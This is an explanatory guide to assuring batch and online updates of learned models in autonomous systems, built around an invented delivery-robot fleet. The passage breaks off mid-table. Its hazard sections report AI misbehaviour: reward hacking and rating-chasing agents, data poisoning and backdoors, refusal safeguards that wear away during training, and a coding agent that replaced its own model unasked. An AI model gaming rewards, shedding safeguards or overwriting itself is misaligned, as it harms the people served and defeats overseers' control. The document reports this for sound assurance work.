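# Assuring updates to the learned models of an autonomous system: offline batch updates and online learning

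## Learned models, batch updates and online learning

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, a survey drone or a parcel-carrying robot, that acts on its surroundings without a person directing each step. Engineers write some of its software by hand, and the rest consists of learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are numbers, often many millions of them. New parameters can change how the machine behaves even if its code stays the same.

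Assurance means showing, with evidence, that an autonomous system is safe enough for its job. Developers gather the evidence on one version of each model and arrange it in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After the system enters service, someone will eventually want to change a model. In a batch update, engineers train a new version offline on collected data and evaluate it before it replaces the old one. In online learning, the model changes during operation as data arrive, without a separate evaluation of each change. A model is locked if its parameters do not change in operation, so a model that receives only batch updates is locked between updates.

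### An invented fleet

Suppose a company's delivery robots carry groceries along city pavements and make 10,000 trips a day. In this invented example, the robots have 2 minor collisions per 10,000 trips, such as a bumped shin or a scraped bicycle, and cause 1 serious injury per million trips. On average, that is two minor collisions a day and one serious injury every 100 days.

Minor collisions are thus 200 times as common as serious injuries, which makes the injuries hard to learn about from experience. If injuries occur independently at a steady rate, the chance that a given week passes without one is about 93%. If a bad update doubled the rate, the chance would still be about 87%.

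### What each kind of model does

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines a machine-learning model as a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs. Three kinds of model matter most in an autonomous machine, and changing the parameters means something different in each.

A perception model turns raw sensor readings into a description of the scene. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car's detector that puts a box around each pedestrian, from which the car estimates the person's position and size. Changing the model's parameters changes the description. A delivery robot might start to detect a low kerb it used to miss, or stop detecting a child in a white coat. Its braking rule is unchanged, but the robot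 brakes differently because the rule receives different inputs.

In its standard form, a world model takes the current state or observation and an action, and predicts the next state or a series of future states, though the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) acknowledges that researchers use the term loosely. The driving model in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has four parts. One compresses the sensor data into a compact internal state, another predicts how that state will change after an action, a third reconstructs what the sensors would show, and the last estimates the reward, a number that scores how well the driving is going. Developers can then train the car's driving policy on drives simulated by the model, so not every training step requires real driving.

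The effect of new parameters depends on how the world model is used. A robot that plans with its world model may, after an update, predict that it will stop within half a metre instead of two. Other developers keep the world model off the vehicle. The driverless-taxi company Waymo (2026), for example, uses one as a simulator that generates camera and lidar (laser-ranging) images of events such as a car coming the wrong way. Updating a simulator does not immediately change any vehicle, but it changes the simulated streets in which the next version trains, and test scores from before and after the update are no longer strictly comparable.

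The policy is the learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. For a self-driving car, this means choosing a steering angle and an acceleration (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, 2022). The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) adds a second input, the human's intent, such as getting from A to B. Changing the policy's parameters changes the system's behavior directly, so the car can brake differently even when the scene and the forecast are the same.

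A driving model is not always separate from the tools used to train and test it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver, a Simulator to train and test it, and a Critic to evaluate it, all centred on one foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to several tasks). A change to that shared model could affect both the Driver and the tools used to evaluate it.

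### Why a locked model goes stale

A system's environment can still change after developers lock its model. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it now receives. Picardi and colleagues list it among the main reasons to retrain a model after deployment.

A model that is not updated can lose much of its accuracy. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) trained a classifier once on questions from the Stack Exchange forums and did not update it for 52 weeks. Its ROC-AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45. Retraining every quarter restored much of the accuracy. In *Temporal Generalization* (2025), a model trained only once, in January 2012, fell further and further behind one updated monthly.

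However, retraining does not always prevent performance from declining. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors over four successive periods, and they were weak from the start. The static detector's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The best retrained detector scored higher throughout, but its score also fell, from 0.30 to 0.22.

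A model's accuracy does not always decline steadily. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of processor and memory load over 16 series of measurements and found no gradual decline common to all of them. The forecasts for one machine went badly wrong in the first weeks and then recovered, apparently because the load came to resemble the training data again. Those for another worsened suddenly between weeks 20 and 25. None of these figures comes from a robot, so an operator of pavement robots has to measure the rate of decay in its own fleet.

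Suppose the delivery fleet's training data run from April to October. On the first snowy morning, the camera images look different and the robots take longer to stop. When tyre grip limits braking, stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between wheel and ground, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A robot moving at 2 metres per second stops in about 0.34 metres on dry stone (μ = 0.6) but needs about 1.4 metres on packed snow (μ = 0.15). A policy that learned when to brake on dry stone will brake too late on snow.

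Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, distinguish virtual drift, in which the mix of inputs changes, from real drift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Snow looks like both, but they reserve "concept drift" for change that nobody could foresee and call colder weather every winter "just part of the concept". Snow is a distribution shift for these robots because their training data lacked it. If the company had collected snow data the winter before, the first snowfall would not have required an update.

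### Why the old test results do not carry over

Once the company retrains, it has two versions to compare. The incumbent is the version now in use, and the candidate is its proposed replacement. The incumbent's test results do not carry over to the candidate, even those that don't concern snow, because a neural network generally has no separate set of parameters for snow. The parameters that help it recognise a snowbank also help it recognise wet leaves, so training on snowbanks can change its output on wet leaves.

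Picardi and colleagues write that developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the data will affect the model, so current practice calls for a full new assessment and a new safety case. They consider this disproportionate for many changes. Under their proposal, "transfer assurance", engineers would need to identify the parts of the safety case that a change may have affected, then reassess only those parts and keep the rest fixed.

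A good average score is not enough to justify an update either. Say the incumbent handles 9,900 of 10,000 recorded street scenes correctly and the candidate handles 9,930. The candidate may have fixed 80 of the incumbent's failures but failed in 50 scenes that the incumbent handled correctly. Each of the 50 is a regression, meaning something the incumbent did correctly or safely that the candidate does not. If most of them involve children stepping off a kerb, the candidate may be more dangerous despite its higher score.

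This is why a batch update needs an acceptance test, the stated conditions that a candidate must meet before deployment. These can include a limit on regressions as well as a minimum average performance. A policy is harder to test because the fleet's logs record what happened after the incumbent braked, but not what would have happened if the candidate had braked earlier. Off-policy evaluation is meant to address this by estimating how a candidate policy would perform from data logged under another policy.

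Any acceptance test will sometimes pass a model it should have failed, and each update is another chance for that mistake. An error budget is the maximum total probability, or expected number, of wrongly accepted updates that the operator allows over the system's life.

### Five questions that separate the modes

The literature uses "online" in more than one sense. Gilbert and colleagues write about reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. They use "online" for methods that explore an environment and update the policy in real time, and "offline" for methods that work from historical data. EASA distinguishes the terms by whether the model's parameters change during operation. Offline learning leaves the model frozen at the end of development, while online learning updates the parameters continuously from operational data.

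For assurance, five questions are more useful than either label:

1. Who approves the change?
2. What do they test before the change takes effect?
3. How soon does it take effect?
4. Can anyone undo it?
5. Do copies of the system come to differ?

Medical regulators already ask for much of this. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of AI-enabled devices to state whether software will make the planned changes automatically or with human involvement, whether all devices will change alike or each will adapt to its own site or patient, and how often updates will come. The FDA's range of update frequency runs from devices that change once a year or less, which it describes as "primarily 'locked'", to devices that change continuously. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same three items in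 its summary of the August 2025 version of the guidance.

With batch updates, the robots would keep their old braking policy after the first snow, perhaps at reduced speed, while engineers collected snow logs, trained a candidate policy and ran the acceptance test. A named person would then approve the candidate, and every robot would receive the same new policy some days or weeks after the snow fell. If collisions rose, the company could carry out a rollback, which returns the deployed system to an earlier model version.

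With online learning, each robot would adjust its own braking after every skid, and by the afternoon it might be stopping in time on its usual streets. But nobody would have tested its new braking rule, and a robot that worked on a steep hill would brake differently from one that worked along the river.

Engineers test the new model before a batch update, but before online learning begins they can test only the learning method and whatever limits they place around it. One such safeguard is a simpler fallback controller, verified in advance, that takes over when the learned controller nears a safety limit. Changes made by online learning are also harder to undo, because the company can restore an earlier state only if each robot has been saving copies of its parameters.

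Read and Žliobaitė argue that streaming data does not by itself require any particular way of learning. Developers can just as well archive the fleet's trip data for monthly training. The University of York's assurance guidance, *Sufficiency of the learning process*, treats the choice between offline and online learning as one that developers must make with the safety requirements in view.

### Cases in between

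Many real arrangements match neither description, and the five questions help to place them.

| Arrangement | Who approves | Test before it acts | Delay | Undo | Do copies differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised batch update | A person | The candidate | Days to months | Rollback | Only during rollout |
| Automated retraining several times a day | Software, sometimes a person as well | The candidate, on automatic tests, or nothing | Hours | Rollback | Only during rollout |
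| Background learning with later approval | A person | A frozen copy of the learner | Days or longer | Rollback | Not in what they do |
| Online learning | No one, change by change | The learning method and its limits | Seconds to hours | Only from saved copies | Yes, unless they share updates |
| Stored memory changes, parameters do not | Usually no one | Usually nothing | Until the next use of the entry | Deletion, if someone can trace the entry | Yes, unless they share a memory |

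Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, provides two examples of rapid retraining. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that can ship a new coding model every five hours, after automatic tests for significant regressions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and mentions no evaluation before release. Both loops produce discrete versions, and the Composer loop is a fast batch update. The Tab loop, which its developers call online, is closer to online learning, more because the paper mentions no such test than because of the loop's speed.

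In background learning, a second copy of the model trains on live data while the original, which is locked, continues to control the system. The copy controls nothing until a person approves it. Engineers must stop the copy from learning before they test it, or the model they deploy will differ from the one they tested. Because the copy has never controlled a real robot, they have only a record of what it would have done, so they again face the problem of off-policy evaluation.

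Agents that rewrite their memory are hard to classify. An agent's policy can be written as a = π(o, m; θ), where a is the action, o the observation, m the stored memory and θ the parameters. Online learning changes θ, whereas a robot that saves the note "ice on the ramp by the station" changes m, and brakes differently when it consults the note the next morning. Because θ is unchanged, the model still counts as locked and the robot falls outside EASA's definition of online learning. Yet the answers to the five questions are almost the same as for online learning: no one approved the note or tested its effect, it takes effect at the next visit to the ramp, and the other robots may never receive it. To bring such a robot under batch control, the company would have to treat the memory as part of the version, freeze it with the parameters, and test and approve the two together.

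## What can go wrong when a deployed system changes its own model

A change to a learned model can make a system less safe even if everyone means well and the training works as designed. An assessor can check a proposed batch update, or a plan for online learning, against the eight hazards in this table, the last of which is the harm of leaving the model unchanged.

| Hazard | Sign to look for | Are batch updates exposed? | Is online learning exposed? |
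|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting rare but critical cases | The average improves while results in a rare condition get worse | Yes, if the test data lack the condition | Yes, as soon as the condition stops occurring |
| Noisy or unrepresentative data | Behaviour swings after a short run of odd readings, or depends on the last street or season | Less to brief noise, but still to a missing season | Yes, strongly |
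| Feedback loops | Some places or actions disappear from the logs | Yes, one version at a time | Yes, continuously |
| A reward that stands in badly for the goal | The reward rises, and so do complaints or near misses | Yes, if the acceptance test uses the same reward | Yes |
| Harm done while exploring | Incidents cluster on trips where the system tried something new | Only if the company collects data by trying new actions | Yes, if the method explores |
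| Poisoned data | Odd behaviour appears with one person, place or cue | Yes, if the tests lack the cue | Yes, often with no one screening the data |
| Worn safeguards | The system carries out unsafe requests it used to refuse | Yes, unless engineers retest the safeguards | Yes |
| No update | A known fault recurs, or accuracy falls as conditions change | Yes, during the wait for approval | Less, if it learns the right thing |

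### Forgetting rare but critical cases

Neural networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The cause lies in what training minimises. If a share p of the training trips are icy, training reduces the average error

L(θ) = (1 − p) L_dry(θ) + p L_ice(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, and L_dry and L_ice are its average errors on dry and icy trips. When p is zero, errors on ice don't count. A small training step of size η then changes the ice error by about −η (∇L_ice · ∇L_dry), where each gradient ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest. If good braking on ice and good braking on dry stone need opposite changes to the parameters, the product in brackets is negative, and each step that improves dry braking makes icy braking worse.

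This could happen to the delivery fleet over one summer. Suppose a winter update taught the robots to brake early on ice, which cut minor collisions from 40 to 12 per 10,000 icy trips. From April to October, the company retrains the policy every month on the latest data, which all comes from dry weather. On dry stone, a robot that brakes later stops less often in people's way, so the policy drifts towards late braking.

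| Pavement | Share of a year's trips | Collisions per 10,000 trips, winter version | Collisions per 10,000 trips, October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 99% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Icy | 1% | 12 | 40 |
| All | 100% | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The October version has the better average, but it has lost everything it learned about ice from the winter update. An acceptance test that used only the summer's trips would make it look 21% safer. On a day when every pavement is icy, the fleet's 10,000 trips would result in about 40 collisions instead of 12. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.05, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs about 4.1 metres to stop. If it starts to brake 1.5 metres from a pedestrian, it hits them at about 1.6 metres per second.

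Monthly updates can also hide the loss by spreading it over many small steps. If the icy rate rises by 4 in each of the seven months, every candidate looks nearly as good on ice as the incumbent it replaces, even if the company tests on ice. To detect the total loss, the company would also have to compare each candidate with the winter version.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured losses like this in driving models. For *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, they collected 1,000 images of unusual road scenes and tested models that answer questions about what a driver sees. They took a general model with three billion parameters and trained it further on driving data, which is called fine-tuning. Its score on traffic questions rose from 28.7 to 35.4, but its recall of noteworthy objects fell from 36.8% to 23.6%. (Another language model did the marking and gave half marks for an object "vaguely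 perceived".) When they trained only a small set of added parameters instead, recall still fell, to 23.8%, and the traffic score fell as well. They also found that fine-tuning had caused one published driving model to overlook kerbs and rocks that the original had recognised, which would matter a good deal to a pavement robot.

*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested updates closer to a fleet's routine. It further trained two planners, models that choose a car's path, on seven groups of logged road scenes, one group after another. None of the 24 final versions drove measurably better in simulation than its starting version. In the 12 runs with a planner called PlanTF, the updates turned 146 passes into failures and only 56 failures into passes. The simulated driving score fell in all 12 runs, although an offline measure, the distance between the planner's path and the human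 driver's, improved in 6 of them.

The measured change also depended on the baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, PlanTF's later driving score on each group of scenes was only 0.007 lower than just after it had trained on that group, but 0.135 lower than the starting version's score. A small net change could also hide many changes on individual scenes. In the main PlanTF runs, an update changed the pass-or-fail result on an average of more than a quarter of the scenes outside the group it trained on. Some of those changes were due to chance, since two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds also gave different results on 4 to 13 of 56 scenes.

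The largest single loss came when the other planner trained last on a group labelled "stationary", and its score fell from 0.82 at the start to 0.32 at the end. When it also rehearsed 512 stored examples from each earlier group, it ended at 0.83. This suggests that the delivery company should keep its winter data and mix some into every summer update. But rehearsal would not fix everything Li and colleagues saw, because forgetting was only part of the problem. Training on all seven groups at once did not beat the starting versions either. Their main test set had only 56 scenes, too few to detect anything but large changes reliably. On a larger set of 630, all eight versions they checked scored below the starting point.

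An online learner can also forget what it learned earlier, and engineers have less time to notice. *Online Adaptation of Learned Vehicle Dynamics Model with Meta-Learning Approach* (2024) names forgetting as a major issue for neural networks that adapt while a vehicle drives. Engineers can give the learner stored examples to rehearse, but they have to choose the examples before they know what it will forget.

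### Noisy or unrepresentative data

Engineers must decide how much weight an online learner gives to new data. Suppose each robot keeps a running estimate m of the friction under its wheels and updates it after each reading x:

m_new = (1 − α) m_old + α x.

A robot on packed snow has a correct friction estimate of 0.15. It then crosses a gritted stretch and takes 20 readings of 0.6. With α = 0.1, the estimate climbs to about 0.55. When the robot turns back onto snow, it predicts a stopping distance of 0.37 metres, but it needs 1.4 metres. Every reading was accurate, but the gritted stretch did not represent the rest of the route.

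A smaller α makes the estimate less sensitive to misleading readings but slower to adapt to real changes, so no setting prevents both errors. With α = 0.01, the same 20 readings raise the estimate only to 0.23. But a robot that drives from dry stone onto snow would need 69 readings to move its estimate halfway to the right value, compared with 7 when α = 0.1.

A batch update pools data from the whole fleet over many weeks, so one gritted street or one faulty sensor has little effect. It is still vulnerable to anything that affects all the data, such as a mild winter or a mistake in the labelling instructions.

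Labels are a particular difficulty after deployment because live data arrive without them. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, built a prototype for the US Navy and tested it on images of rotated digits. The software labelled images itself and added those it had labelled with confidence to its training data, so a confident mistake could become a training example. A classifier trained only on digits turned by up to 10 degrees scored 100% on digits turned by 10 to 20 degrees, but 22% on those turned by 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining extended the range of angles the classifiers could handle when the angle changed slowly, but made little difference when it changed quickly, perhaps because the classifiers were already mislabelling the images they needed to learn from.

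### Feedback loops

A system's actions affect which data it collects next. Suppose a ramp delays 10% of trips and the detour around it delays 15%, so the ramp is the better route. Each robot learns alone and tries the ramp twice. For 1% of robots (0.1 × 0.1), both trips are delayed, and those robots take the detour from then on. They gather no more data about the ramp, so nothing corrects their mistake. A robot that is too optimistic about a route keeps using it and eventually collects the data that corrects its estimate.

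Another feedback loop can hide failures. If a remote operator takes over whenever a robot hesitates at a difficult crossing, the logs fill up with safe crossings. Unless the logs also record who was in control, the next version will train on the operator's successes as though they were the robot's. The data will look good to engineers who review the batch, and they may even withdraw the operator.

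A loop can also start from a single event. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent, a language model that consulted records of its earlier cases before acting. They tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and after that it associated refunds with good ratings. An assessor projecting the trend from the first 50 rounds would have seen no sign of the problem.

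### Rewards that stand in badly for the goal

The refund case is also an example of a bad proxy. The company wanted well-served customers, but the agent had learned to collect high ratings. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that standard reinforcement-learning methods are prone to this kind of failure, called reward hacking, in which a system gains reward through a flaw in the stated objective.

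Even a sensible-looking reward can have such a flaw. Imagine that the delivery robots earn 1 point for each punctual delivery and lose 50 for each recorded collision. A faster style of driving raises punctual deliveries from 90% to 94% and minor collisions from 2 to 6 per 10,000 trips. The average reward per trip changes by

0.04 − 50 × 0.0004 = +0.02,

so training favours the style that triples the collisions. The penalty would have to exceed 100 points to reverse this. Near misses cost nothing at all, since the reward counts only collisions.

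Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the ratings they had earned. Seven leading models of 2025 followed the ratings against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. They never did so without the histories. In one medical case, a model reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the 71.8% does not measure how often this would happen in service. However, the problem has also occurred in real products. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model flattered its users, and Cursor's developers have dealt with reward exploitation in their coding model.

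A batch review can catch a bad proxy only if the review measures something other than that proxy. If the company trains models to earn points and then accepts whichever candidate earns the most points, the faster robots will pass the review.

### Harm done while exploring

A robot has to brake later to learn what happens when it does. Suppose an online learner tries this on 1% of trips, or 100 a day, and the collision rate on those trips rises from 2 per 10,000 to 20. The experiment adds about 0.18 collisions a day, or one every five or six days, involving people who never agreed to take part.

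Learning only from logged data avoids this, as Qi and colleagues point out, but leaves the system vulnerable to distribution shift. If the current model never braked later than 1 metre from an obstacle, a new model that waits until half a metre will first do so after release, on every robot that receives the update. A batch update is therefore also a kind of experiment on the public unless engineers have tested the new behaviour in simulation or on a closed course.

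### Poisoned data

Poisoning means planting misleading data for a model to learn from. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called it the company's latest experiment in real-time machine learning, and Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* explains that it used people's replies to refine its conversational model. Within hours the account was repeating racist messages and then generating its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users and shut Tay down after 16 hours, so a daily review would have come too late. It is hard to tell how much of the damage came from learning, because some of the output was plain repetition and Microsoft at first released few details.

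People could do something similar to a delivery robot. Teenagers who jump in front of one ten times in an afternoon might teach it to avoid their street, or to stop abruptly whenever it detects a school uniform. If the robot makes 20 trips a day and learns only from its own trips, the pranks affect up to half of that day's data, compared with at most 10 trips in a fleet-wide batch of 10,000. Pooling the data weakens a casual attack, but if a poisoned batch passes the acceptance test, every robot receives the updated model.

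A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, so ordinary tests can miss it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data to poisoned data can create a backdoor even where the poisoned data alone has little effect. A company that screens each month's logs separately therefore also needs to test the model it trains on the combined logs.

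### Safeguards worn away by ordinary training

Some safeguards are learned. For example, a delivery robot that takes spoken instructions may have learned to refuse when a customer tells it to cut across the tram tracks. Logs of completed deliveries contain almost no refusals, so a model that trains on them can forget to refuse, just as it can forget other cases missing from its training data.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning quickly eroded safeguards, even when users meant no harm. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) tracked this decline in three small language models that trained on problems they generated themselves, for 500 steps with each of two algorithms. At the start, the models refused 96–99% of 520 harmful requests. By the end they refused about 70–75%, and most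 of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested became less safe after training on self-generated data, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training on one of the models raised its share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Repairing a safeguard after an update may therefore be harder than checking for its loss before release.

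A system with a locked model can still become less safe if it keeps a memory. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent store strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories only as references, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%.

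The evidence closest to robotics comes from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models as agents in a simulated household. After storing experience from harmless chores, all seven carried out more harmful instructions than before, with increases of 3.3 to 11.9 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0%. In a follow-up with five of the models, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length, and the rates stayed fairly close to their original levels, so longer prompts were not the cause.

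Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the stored experience, which teaches agents how to complete tasks but little about when to hold back. When agents could also store refusals, they became safer but began to refuse harmless requests. A delivery company's robots, for example, could stop crossing tram tracks on request but also refuse to use a marked crossing.

It is harder to say how common such failures are. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed agents with personal assistants that rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. Across all the candidate tests, the self-modifying agents failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the fixed agents in 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer than the one on the selected tests, where the self-modifying agents failed 316 times out of 720 and the fixed agents never did, because the researchers had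 looked for tests that only the self-modifying agents would fail. Even the full set of candidate tests came from a search for failures, so neither 32% nor 24% is a rate to expect in ordinary use.

In the 720 selected tests, the self-modifying agents also completed more tasks than the fixed agents (47% compared with 36%). A company that judged the change only by completed tasks would have approved it.

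All these agents changed because someone had set them up to do so. Theorists have long considered agents that might rewrite their own goals, and in September 2026 Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported that a coding agent had replaced its own underlying model without being asked to. A batch review doesn't help if software can bypass it, so an assessor also needs to know which people and programs have permission to overwrite the model's files.

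### The harm of not updating

A company could avoid most of these hazards by never changing the model, but the model would then keep all its existing faults. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call regular updates a prerequisite for safe deployment in critical settings, but add that complete re-validation is often too costly or too slow, or impossible without the original training data. Requiring a full retest of every change can therefore prevent a company from fixing faults.

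Refusing the winter update would leave the delivery fleet with roughly 100 avoidable minor collisions a year. The fleet makes about 36,500 icy trips a year, and the old policy has 28 more minor collisions per 10,000 of them than the new one.

Delaying an update can also cause harm, and how much depends on the weather. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the candidate has a hidden fault that adds 3 collisions per 10,000 trips, and that the company would need two weeks to notice it and roll back. The expected harm from releasing the candidate now is 0.05 × 3 × 14, or about 2 collisions. A single fully icy day without the update adds 28. The company therefore has good reason to hurry in January, but in July it can test for another month without adding collisions on ice. This comparison leaves out serious injuries, and even a small chance of a fault that causes them could make waiting the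 better choice in January too.

Field tests show that supervised updates can improve driving. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes nine cycles of driving and fine-tuning, in which a human expert took control when necessary. When another vehicle cut in from the side, the expert usually stopped abruptly. Over time, the system learned to pass behind the other vehicle instead, which avoided unnecessary stops. That was only one scenario, and Li and colleagues' planners failed to improve in simulation, so more training doesn't guarantee better driving.

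Some changes happen too fast for any batch process. For example, a high-speed ground vehicle's grip can change from one stretch of ground to the next. *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (2025) presents a method that adjusts a model of the vehicle's motion within seconds, and reports tests on ice. If the model stops adapting after the first adjustment, it will not account for the next change of surface.

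If the delivery company refuses an update, it could still keep the robots indoors on icy days or lower their top speed. At 0.5 metres per second, a robot stops on ice in about 25 centimetres, so even the October version, which starts to brake 1.5 metres from a pedestrian, would stop in time.

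## Carrying out a human-supervised batch update

Suppose the delivery company decides to update its robots after the first snow. Its staff settle the reason for the change and the data they will use, then retrain the model. They work out what the change can affect, test for regressions, review the results, and approve or reject the retrained model. If they approve it, they release it in stages, monitor it, and roll it back if it does harm.

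### Fixing the reason and the data

Before retraining a model, the company has to decide whether it needs a new one. Picardi and colleagues note that restricting where or when a system operates can sometimes deal with a change in its surroundings. If the company does retrain, it should write down the intended improvement in measurable terms, such as "cut minor collisions on icy pavements from 40 to 12 per 10,000 trips", because otherwise almost any improved figure could be counted as success.

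The engineers then freeze the data and set part of it aside for the final tests. A common mistake is to split the data at random. Video frames from one trip look alike, so if some go into training and others into the test, the candidate can score well by recognising a street it has already seen. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, recommends reporting results on unfamiliar routes and maps separately from results on random splits.

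*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that the data should have. For the snow update, relevance means that the images come from the same cameras at the same height as on the robots. Completeness means that they include slush and snow at night. Accuracy means that the labels mark the kerb correctly even where snow covers it, and balance means that the pedestrians include enough children.

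As with takeovers by a remote operator, the logs have to record what each robot did as well as what its policy proposed. Otherwise, if the fallback controller brakes when the policy proposed to keep going, a world model trained on these logs will learn that the action of keeping going makes the robot stop.

This is also the time to set the thresholds of the acceptance test. Wang and colleagues recommend declaring them before anyone inspects the final results, which makes it harder to move a threshold to pass a candidate that narrowly missed it.

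### Retraining

The main decision in retraining is how much of the model may change. The obvious method is to go back to the original pretrained model and train it again on the old and new data together. According to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), this improves accuracy but causes many regressions. The remedy in its title is to blend the two sets of parameters,

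θ = α θ_incumbent + (1 − α) θ_candidate,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. A larger α keeps the model closer to the incumbent, at the risk of losing some of what the candidate learned.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that regressions are most likely when a classifier learns new classes, and that even confident, correct predictions can become wrong. If the robots' detector gains the class "snow pile", the engineers should also retest it on objects it already recognised, such as white prams and parked scooters.

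Companies often put several changes into one candidate, such as snow data, a new reward and a new camera calibration. If the candidate regresses, nobody knows which change caused it. Engineers can find out by training extra versions that each leave out one change, so three changes require three more training runs.

### Working out what the change can affect

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned model. It has six stages, which run alongside development:

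1. Define the model's role and its safety requirements within the whole system.
2. Translate those into requirements that engineers can test a model against.
3. Justify the data.
4. Justify the way the model learned.
5. Verify the model on data it has not met.
6. Check that it still meets the system's requirements once installed.

At each stage, engineers fill in part of a standard argument, so the finished safety case links every claim to its evidence.

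Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car's stop-sign detector. It must find a sign on the planned path in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The engineers translate these requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which reflects missed signs, false detections and misplaced boxes. The detector must maintain that score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. Because a single score could hide a trade-off between missed signs and false detections, the engineers must also show that reaching 0.90 ensures the detector meets all three original requirements.

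AMLAS is mainly for models trained offline by supervised learning, so it fits the robots' pedestrian detector better than a braking policy trained by reinforcement learning.

Picardi and colleagues proposed transfer assurance so that engineers would not have to repeat all six stages after every retraining. Before the system is first deployed, engineers go through the safety case, identify what would make each assumption false, and build monitors to detect it. For example, if they assumed that a speech recogniser would receive only adult voices, a monitor checks for voices that don't sound adult. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants a change, people judge which claims the change undermines and write a change impact report. They then plan the retraining and the new assurance work together, because a narrower retraining may leave more of the old evidence valid.

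Suppose the delivery company retrains only the later layers of its detector for snow and leaves the early layers frozen. Its engineers might sort their evidence like this:

| Evidence | After the snow update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis of kerbs and crossings | Keep, and add snow hazards | The streets and the robots are the same |
| Checks on the labels of old images | Keep | Nobody has changed the labels |
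| Checks on the labels of snow images | Create | The images are new |
| Tests of the frozen layers | Keep for old conditions | The same image still gives the same output there |
| Tests of the whole detector, in all weathers | Redo | The retrained layers affect every image |
| Driving tests of the braking policy | Redo | The policy now receives different inputs |
| Alarm thresholds of monitors | Recheck | Engineers set them using the old detector's scores |

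Most of the work saved is on hazards and data. Engineers must repeat any test of the robot's final behaviour unless they can show that the change cannot affect that behaviour. The most common mistake is to recheck only the model that changed. Wang and colleagues warn that a new model of how the world responds can invalidate safety filters that rely on its predictions, and that a change of sensor or software can invalidate limits on response time.

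Transfer assurance is also unfinished. In 2023, Picardi and colleagues had no strategy for assuring part of an incrementally trained model, and there was no guidance on when to gather more data, relabel it or restrict the system's use.

### Counting regressions

Suppose the incumbent handles 95% of recorded scenes correctly and the candidate handles 96%. The results might break down as follows:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
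|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 93% | 2% | 95% |
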